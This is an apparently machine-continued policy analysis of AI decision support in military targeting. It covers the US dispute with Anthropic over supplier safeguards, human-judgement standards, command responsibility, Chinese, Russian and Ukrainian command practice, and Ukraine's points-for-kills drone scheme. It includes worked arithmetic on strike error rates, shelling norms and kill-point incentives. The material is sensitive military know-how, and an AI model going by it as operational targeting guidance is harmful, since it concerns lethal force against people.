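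The talks cover autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty might not affect software that recommends targets for a person to approve. States could all accept the treaty and still disagree about whether an officer with a long queue of targets to review is actually in control.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that make AI models can also limit how armed forces use them, through contract terms or safeguards in the model. Liang reported that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

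The Cove reports that an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied the company an emergency stay on 8 April. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

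The war with Iran began the day after the order, and US forces reportedly used Claude in the first day's strikes. Armed forces evidently can't always stop using a supplier immediately. Much of the public argument was about machines that fire by themselves, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not have stopped Claude from suggesting targets, since people approved the strikes. Neither the company's limit nor Directive 3000.09 clearly covers that work.

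NSPM-11 then made the government's position general. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal describes a narrower condition for ending contracts, a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and says officials can grant waivers of up to a year. Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

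The government has a good argument against letting a supplier switch off a system during an operation, since soldiers may be depending on it. Elected leaders and commanders also answer for a war in a way that a company doesn't. But "any lawful use" is a poor test of whether a model is good enough for a task. It may be lawful to ask a language model to estimate how many people are in a building but reckless to rely on the answer, and the supplier may know that better than anyone.

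A contract could deal with this by listing the tasks the supplier has tested the model on, the conditions of each test and the errors found. The government could still use the model for other tasks, but a named official would have to sign for that. This would keep the choice with the government and leave a record of who made it. If a dispute led the force to replace the model, it could use the same list to see which tasks needed testing again.

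### Precautions and command responsibility

The standards above add to the law of war without replacing it. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected, and warn civilians if circumstances allow. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, though it accepts many of these duties as customary law.

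"Feasible" means what is practical in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer under rocket fire can do less checking than one planning next week's attack. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Whether the strike hit civilians or a real target therefore doesn't prove whether anyone took the care the law requires.

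Command responsibility covers a superior's failure to control subordinates. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, commanders must prevent breaches, stop them and report them. Commanders may themselves be guilty if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that a subordinate was breaking the law or about to, and didn't do what they could to prevent or punish it.

This rule fits software badly because it depends on a subordinate having committed a breach, and software can't be guilty of one. The officer who approved the strike may not have committed one either, if she made an honest and reasonable mistake. Writers who fear a "responsibility gap" have in mind cases like this, where civilians die although everyone involved acted reasonably. The gap is smaller than it first appears, because commanders also have their own duty to take precautions when planning attacks,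 and that planning includes choosing the software, its threshold and the number of reviewers.

Criminal liability is narrower than responsibility in general. A war crime usually requires intent, and lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough. An officer can therefore fail in her duty and lose her post for it without having committed a war crime.

### Eighty approvals in a shift

Suppose the officer at the river approves 80 machine nominations in an eight-hour shift. She has six minutes for each if she never takes a break. Analysts have already removed the obvious mistakes, but 5 per cent of the targets she approves are still wrong, including a family's lorry.

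She had 95 per cent confidence in each nomination and might reasonably have believed that this was enough. Over the shift, however, the expected number of wrong strikes is four, and if the errors are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one. Over 30 such shifts, the expected number is 120. Whoever planned the shift could have calculated these figures beforehand.

The officer answers for what she did with each nomination. If the lorry was parked and threatening nobody, and a drone could have taken a better picture within ten minutes, waiting was feasible. A long queue doesn't excuse skipping that check. If the lorry appeared to be a launcher about to fire, she had less time and a better defence. She should also report that she can't review targets properly at this pace. The Cove notes that officers in her position can say no, although saying it 80 times in a shift is hard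 when everyone else wants the queue cleared.

The commander who set the threshold answers for the pace and the error rate. The first few wrong strikes might have been hard to foresee. Once the damage assessments showed the commander about four per shift, the commander needed to raise the threshold, add reviewers or order fewer strikes. If the commander changed nothing, the later deaths would be much harder to describe as accidents. Command responsibility could also apply if the officer had knowingly approved unlawful targets to clear the queue and the commander had reason to know.

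A tester is responsible for telling these two what the software could and couldn't do. For example, it may have had a 1 per cent error rate on a desert range but never been tried on farmland. A tester who hid the lack of farmland testing, or signed for a test that never took place, should face discipline and possibly prosecution for the deception. If the tester reported it clearly, responsibility passes to whoever fielded the software despite the warning. Testers need copies of their warnings because an inquiry may start years later.

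Pressure for speed can distort this division. Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This discourages officials from blocking a useful defence out of habit, but it also biases them towards approving requests unless approvals need an equally full explanation. A similar rule would bias officers towards accepting software's recommendations. The memo would be a worse model for software that nominates people and buildings as targets than it is for defences against drones.

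Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This holds whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime, so a victim's family may have a claim even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Victims often have no court in which to bring such a claim, so a voluntary system of investigation and payment is important.

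The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS put the responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software. That is right but incomplete. It would be unfair to hold only the operator responsible just because she pressed the button. The commander had time and advice when choosing the threshold, and that choice affected all 80 strikes.

An inquiry can divide responsibility this way only if the records survive. They should include the version of the model, its settings, what the officer saw on her screen, how long she looked at it, and any warnings from testers. If they showed only her final click, she would look like the only person who had made a decision. The Senate draft would require some of these records for the systems it covers.

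### A flexible standard or a precise one

The United States has deliberately kept its requirement for human judgement vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in a 2016 statement that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A fixed minimum of five minutes per target would leave a ship under missile attack too little time to defend itself, and an officer could meet it by spending five minutes looking at an outdated photograph of a building.

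Precise rules also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. A rule that names a particular technique may not cover its replacement, and a supplier could design a product to fall just outside the definition. Horowitz made a similar point when defending the 2023 directive, whose writers meant it to suit technologies they couldn't foresee.

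But an officer can't obey a standard if she can't tell what would break it. She has no way to know whether eighty approvals a shift allow an appropriate level of judgement, or whether 160 would be too many. Commanders could double the pace without changing the policy. Outsiders have the same difficulty when they try to hold a government to its promise. The objection also applies to meaningful human control, which Just Security finds equally ambiguous.

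The two positions conflict less if a directive or treaty states the principle and a force then writes precise rules for each kind of use. The Cove proposes a matrix for these rules. It covers five stages of targeting, from surveillance to assessing the result, three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive), and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending one, and recommending and executing it). That makes 45 cells, each with its own standard. A small staff could write a short rule for each cell in a few months, and could revise one without revisiting the others.

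When software recommends a dynamic target, the rule might require a second source less than 30 minutes old, a legal adviser on call and a cap on the nominations each reviewer handles per hour. When a missile is already approaching a ship, the rule might require only that the captain has approved the system's limits and that somebody can stop it. Following either rule would count as appropriate judgement, and an inspector could check whether a unit had done so.

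The Cove also suggests procedures that a unit could try now. An operator would state aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving. Strikes above a certain risk would need a second person's approval. A legal adviser would work through five questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what they would ask if they had ten more seconds.

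Crews could come to recite these exchanges without thinking. The question about independent evidence is the most useful because somebody can check the answer afterwards. If the only evidence for a launcher is the software's label, the answer is no, and the officer has a reason to refuse regardless of how confident she feels or how many nominations are waiting.

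## Different answers in China, Russia and Ukraine

China, Russia and Ukraine all want software that helps commanders find targets and choose plans, but their forces have very different experience. China last fought a major war in 1979. Russian officers inherited Soviet methods of planning by calculation, and Ukraine has had to change its methods while fighting a larger enemy. Most public evidence about China concerns its published aims. Outsiders can observe what Russian drones do but see little of how Russian headquarters work. Ukraine provides the most evidence of actual use, though much of it comes from officials promoting their own programmes.

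| | China | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The commander, under Communist Party control | The commander, usually within a detailed plan from above | Commanders at several levels, with drone crews proposing some targets |
| What rules fix | The party's authority over the force | Norms for firepower, movement and supply | The reward for each type of confirmed hit |
| What automation should remedy | Slow decisions, inexperience and perhaps distrusted officers | Slow calculation, jamming and reliance on drone operators | Scattered information and slow supply of equipment |
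| Where lessons come from | Foreign wars, exercises and simulation | Combat in Ukraine | Combat, often through individual units |

### China's intelligentised warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to develop in stages. In "informatised" warfare, networks connect sensors, headquarters and precision weapons. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI also helps interpret the information, choose a plan and direct unmanned forces. Iida (2022) explains that PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with officers and AI complementing each other. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front line.

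The PLA has long studied American and NATO command to catch up. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, finds that the PLA now sees AI, particularly in command decisions, as an opportunity to challenge their military dominance. But its researchers expect AI-enabled command to be a long way off, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. They want better simulations to train troops who have never fought and to generate data for a future "command brain". The obstacles include political risk, unreliable models and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

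Purchasing documents show that the PLA is pursuing these aims. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including some for decision-support systems and data-fusion software. A request shows what an office wanted to buy, but not whether the product worked or reached a unit. CW Pakistan says China has deployed an AI system to coordinate several units, but no official account or observed exercise appears to confirm this.

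In the PLA, a unit's commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and party committees settle major questions. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, is at the top. A plan recommended by software therefore goes to a commander who already has to satisfy both military and party superiors.

### Whether AI is meant to replace distrusted officers

In March 2026 Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command. They suggested that the leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. *The rise of algorithmic war*, an opinion piece in Annahar, relays a similar suggestion from the research organisation RAND that the PLA may use AI to address weaknesses in its commanders' abilities.

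*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) compares this claim with what the PLA tells its own members. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the commission's newspaper, *People's Liberation Army Daily*, published between January 2018 and June 2026. The newspaper consistently says that AI should process information and propose options, and that the commander should make the final decision. The main reason it gives is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The number of articles stating that the commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

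The paper repeated this old position more often mainly because it wrote about AI more often. Statements of the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold, while articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. Lim also counted articles by keyword, so an article that only explained "human in the loop" might have been counted as endorsing it.

Lim treats the articles as evidence that the PLA as an institution rejects replacing commanders with AI. They are a good reason to doubt that replacement is official doctrine, but they can't show what Xi wants, because leaders could praise commanders in public while buying software to depend on them less. The articles are also weak evidence that officers are resisting Xi, because the newspaper belongs to the commission he chairs.

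The distrust itself is easier to document. On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven members remain, Xi and an officer who spent his career in discipline inspection. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent occupants.

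But the purges don't prove that distrust explains the purchases. The United States is buying similar software without a comparable purge, and any army would like to plan faster. Stronger evidence would be specifications for tools that let a higher headquarters bypass junior commanders, or that report commanders who reject the software's recommendations.

### Bad reports and Chinese warnings

Purges could make the software worse. Suppose a brigade has 45 working vehicles but its frightened commander reports 60. A planning tool would then plan a river crossing with 15 vehicles that don't exist. A general who knew the brigade might doubt the figure, but software trained on years of inflated reports would have no basis for flagging it. Lim points out that this problem mostly affects tools that use reports from people. A system that finds submarines from sensor data is much less affected.

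The PLA openly discusses poor data. Lim found about 340 articles connecting AI with training data and its quality. Some warned that skewed data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets, or that a model might score well in tests and perform badly in practice. None linked the purges to officers' incentive to lie, and that incentive to the data AI learns from. Officers may discuss this in classified reports, but they can't debate it in their main newspaper, which makes it harder to turn the lesson into doctrine.

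Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so even published results from PLA exercises are doubtful evidence of how well AI-assisted command works.

Some Chinese authors also defend human judgement on military grounds. Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the PLA's armoured forces academy, accepts that working with machines makes fighting more efficient but argues that winning needs human initiative and creativity. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), which describes Wang's view, adds its own concern that soldiers in a conflict might rely on language models so heavily that the models' answers displace the norms and manuals the PLA developed in peacetime.

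### Russia's calculated norms

Soviet officers planned with norms, standard figures for how much force, ammunition or time a task needs. They also calculated the "correlation of forces", a comparison of the two sides' strength that weighted different weapons differently. The commander still made the decision, but these figures limited the sensible options and let a superior check the plan quickly. This method suited a large conscript army whose junior officers often had little experience, and it is closer to detailed command than to mission command.

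Under a hypothetical norm of 150 shells per hectare of an enemy position, shelling a platoon dug in across 4 hectares would take 600 shells. Six guns firing five shells a minute each would take 20 minutes, so the infantry would know when to advance. A computer can do this arithmetic instantly and redo it if one gun breaks down.

Before 2022 Russia developed automated command systems that fitted this approach, including ESU TZ for tactical units and Andromeda-D for airborne troops. They were meant to give headquarters a common map, speed up calculations and send orders down the chain of command. Such systems seem better suited to carrying out a central plan faster than to giving junior officers more freedom. Little recent public evidence shows how widely Russian headquarters used them in Ukraine or how closely staffs still follow the old norms.

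The war has undermined some of the assumptions behind such calculations. Russian infantry now often moves in cells of two or three soldiers, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. If the platoon in the example spreads out over 100 hectares, the same norm calls for 15,000 shells, and the six guns would need more than eight hours to fire them. It makes more sense to find each small group with a drone and attack it separately. A staff can still calculate how many drones it needs, but it must revise the figure whenever the enemy changes radio frequencies or puts up nets.

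Russian forces have adapted effectively. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (Stepanenko, 2025) concluded that new combinations of drones and tactics were helping Russian troops advance by striking targets just behind the Ukrainian front. According to *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* (Gusiev), specialised units such as Rubicon target vehicles, communications and Ukrainian drone crews. Some of their drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so jamming can't block the signal.

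These successes don't show that AI now runs the Russian attack, since a person can fly a fibre-optic drone all the way to its target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop drones that need fewer human operators and can cope with jamming.

Russia has also tried to bring its drone units under more central control. In *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, Stepanenko says this may make them less effective. Central control could spread good methods quickly and make training more consistent, but it could also separate crews from the infantry they support or delay urgent changes to their equipment. Outsiders can see new methods spreading between Russian units, but have much less evidence of how those methods enter official manuals.

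### Delta and Ukrainian drone crews

Ukrainian units share information through Delta, a battlefield-management system that volunteers helped create. It combines satellite intelligence, unit reports and drone video so that commanders can plan beyond the targets in front of them, according to a Business Insider report republished by Low (2026), in *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*. A crew that finds a rocket launcher can mark it on the shared map for a neighbouring unit that may be better placed to attack. Artillery units also use Kropyva, a mapping program that helps them calculate how to aim their guns.

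Delta doesn't determine who may attack. CEPA describes drone teams that work from objectives that headquarters sets but can also propose targets. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told critics that his units serve the commanders of the army corps whose sectors they work in. Ukraine doesn't appear to have published a general account of which targets each level of command may approve.

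Ukraine's forces are often called decentralised, which is clearest in how they get equipment. Units work directly with manufacturers and test new products in combat. Senior commanders may control assaults more tightly. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in a Ukrainian brigade, complained that his superiors had sent valuable specialists on badly prepared attacks. One officer's complaint can't describe a whole army, but units that choose their own drones may still be unable to refuse a bad plan.

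### How the points scheme works

Ukraine first tested the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, in 2024. A unit attacks a target and submits video of the result. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim should have at least two supporting videos. Staff in Kyiv check the claim and award points. The unit logs in through Delta to an online shop, Brave1 Market, and spends the points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment. A state agency pays the manufacturer, which delivers directly to the unit.

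The scheme is now a major source of equipment. About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports orders totalling more than 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year.

Ukraine keeps the full list of point values secret. Officials and soldiers have disclosed some values, but these change often and may already be out of date.

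| Target | Earlier value | Latest reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | No newer figure |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 8 (August 2025) |
| Infantry soldier killed | About 6 | 12 |
| Infantry soldier wounded | No earlier figure | 8 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | About 24 |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | No earlier figure | Five times an ordinary Shahed drone |

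The earlier launcher and tank values come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The later tank value and the 25 points for a pilot come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* still gave six points for a soldier in mid-2026, but The Washington Post reported that officials had doubled the reward the previous autumn and that drone pilots were worth twice as much as infantry. The value for a wounded soldier comes from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. The latest change found is the rule on jet-powered drones, reported by the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

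The changes followed a shift in Russian tactics. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back and begun to rely on small infantry groups. If the reward for destroying a tank hasn't changed since August 2025, killing an infantry soldier now earns more.

The scheme fixes what a unit receives for a confirmed result, but the commander still decides what to attack. The points influence that decision, much as weights do in a planning matrix. Suppose a drone sent against nearby infantry has a 40 per cent chance of killing a soldier, worth 12 points, so the crew can expect 4.8 points on average. A drone sent against a supply truck far behind the front has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the truck is worth 10 points, so the crew can expect 2. The truck would have to be worth 24 points to match the infantry.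 But if it carries batteries for thirty Russian drone crews, destroying it might help the brigade far more than killing one soldier.

Kyiv can change the points it awards to influence what crews do. In January 2026 the defence ministry planned to tie points to the target's distance, partly to encourage attacks on supply routes and enemy drone crews, according to hi-tech.ua. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded. These points matter because a brigade may need a drone to watch a ford all night, even though the crew would earn more by hunting soldiers elsewhere.

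### Whether the points changed what crews attack

O'Leary argued in early 2026 that the points had given units a false incentive to attack infantry at the front. Meanwhile, Russian drones were destroying the vehicles and crews that supported Ukraine's defence. He wanted the units to strike equipment, launch sites and communications 20 to 40 kilometres away.

Brovdi's reply supports part of this complaint. His forces hit targets at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres, and infantry made up 39 per cent of their targets instead of the planned 30. But he blamed a shortage of units and the corps commanders, who all asked for attacks on infantry. His forces covered less than a third of the 1,200-kilometre front.

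Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer from O'Leary's former brigade, thought O'Leary was essentially right but added a technical reason why crews attacked close to the front. Russian jamming blocked the frequencies that most Ukrainian attack drones used for video, and Russian crews shot down reconnaissance drones within 15 to 20 minutes. Higher points for distant trucks wouldn't help a crew whose drones couldn't reach them. The points may have encouraged attacks close to the front, but pressure from commanders and the limits of their equipment also kept crews attacking there.

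Meduza's *For years Ukrainian strikes stalled within a few kilometers of the front* (2026) found that the median distance of confirmed strikes from Ukrainian-held territory rose from a few kilometres to a few dozen in May and June 2026. Soldiers and analysts interviewed by Business Insider credited the points with encouraging deeper strikes, but Ukraine was also introducing new drones and planning its attacks better.

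Meduza's result is useful because it doesn't rely on the ministry's totals, but it does depend on people being as likely to locate a distant strike as a close one. If units began publishing more videos of distant strikes, the median would rise even if the crews' behaviour hadn't changed. It is also hard to separate the effect of the points from that of the new drones, because nearly every drone unit is enrolled and there are few others to compare. Ukraine could learn more by changing a point value in some corps a month before the others, then comparing what crews with similar equipment attacked.

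Whether a focus on infantry is a distortion also depends on whose priorities count. Kyiv has said it wants to inflict 50,000 Russian casualties a month, more than Russia can replace. A crew that chases infantry may serve that aim while neglecting its brigade's need to stop supplies. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told The Washington Post that killing infantry alone wouldn't win the war. Corps commanders could resolve some of these conflicts if they had a limited pool of extra points to award for the targets that mattered most in their sectors.

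### False claims, competition and the law

Rewards also give units a reason to exaggerate. In *Destruction rating*, Butusov investigated a brigade that claimed the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024. Its records counted some soldiers more than once, listed two four-man assault groups whose deaths the video didn't show, and included an undamaged armoured vehicle. Checkers deducted 300 points. Butusov, who had himself proposed the rating system, describes these as errors in verification rather than deliberate fraud. The case shows that the checks could catch mistakes once other units complained, but not how many went unnoticed.

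The remedy was to let neighbouring units check each other's claims, though Butusov warned that seeing each other's results also made them compete for targets. Two crews may chase the same soldier while nobody watches the road. Bohdan Krotevych, then chief of staff of the Azov brigade, objected to a separate proposal for a digital rating of combat effectiveness. He said that if commanders thought only about ratings, "we're all screwed", according to dev.ua's *If commanders only think about ratings, then we're all screwed*.

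One person quoted by The Independent called the scheme a "self-reinforcing cycle" because units that kill more soldiers get more drones to kill others. Suppose two battalions each kill half the soldiers within reach. One faces 100 a month and earns 600 points, while the other faces 20 and earns 120. The first may need more drones now, but the second will be short if Russia attacks its quiet sector next. Regular state supplies continue alongside the scheme and reduce this risk.

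A more serious problem is that killing a soldier earns four more points than wounding one. The law of war forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) examines how such game-like rewards could affect compliance with the law. The Washington Post described a video from April 2026 in which a soldier threw up his hands and ran as a drone approached. The Post interpreted this as panic, but a crew with seconds to decide might not be able to tell panic from surrender. Ukraine could remove one bad incentive by awarding the same points for putting a soldier out of action as for killing one. Since reviewers already watch the videos, they could also refuse points for unlawful attacks and refer those attacks to investigators.

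### How Ukrainian practice becomes doctrine

Much of Ukraine's new practice starts in individual units. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) studied a small group of units deliberately chosen for their unusual success. These units divide the battlefield into a contact area, a middle area from which the enemy supports its front-line troops, and a deep area where it assembles and resupplies. They combine different weapons across all three. Because of how the units were chosen, the paper describes a promising method rather than the ordinary practice of the Ukrainian army.

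Other units can copy such methods through training, lessons-learned staff and personal contact. The points scheme also provides money, and in March 2026 the ministry introduced a points multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated*. The government can also see from purchases which equipment units want, though a drone may be popular because it is cheap or familiar rather than because it is the most effective.

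Much less is public about how any of this enters official Ukrainian doctrine. A video can show that an attack worked, but another brigade also needs to know the weather, the jamming conditions, how many attempts failed and what the crew would do differently. The ministry could pay the innovation bonus only after a unit had written this down and a second unit had used the method successfully.

Senior leaders also have to agree on what to adopt. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who had championed the points scheme. Fedorov accused the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrsky, of blocking modernisation, and Zelenskyy said the two couldn't work together unless he mediated, according to KANW's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). Syrsky later lost his post too. Ukraine's armed forces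 announced that his successor, Mykhailo Drapatyi, had named air defence and unmanned systems as his priorities. The points scheme is based on a Cabinet resolution, so it didn't automatically end when Fedorov left, but the new leaders can change which targets it rewards.
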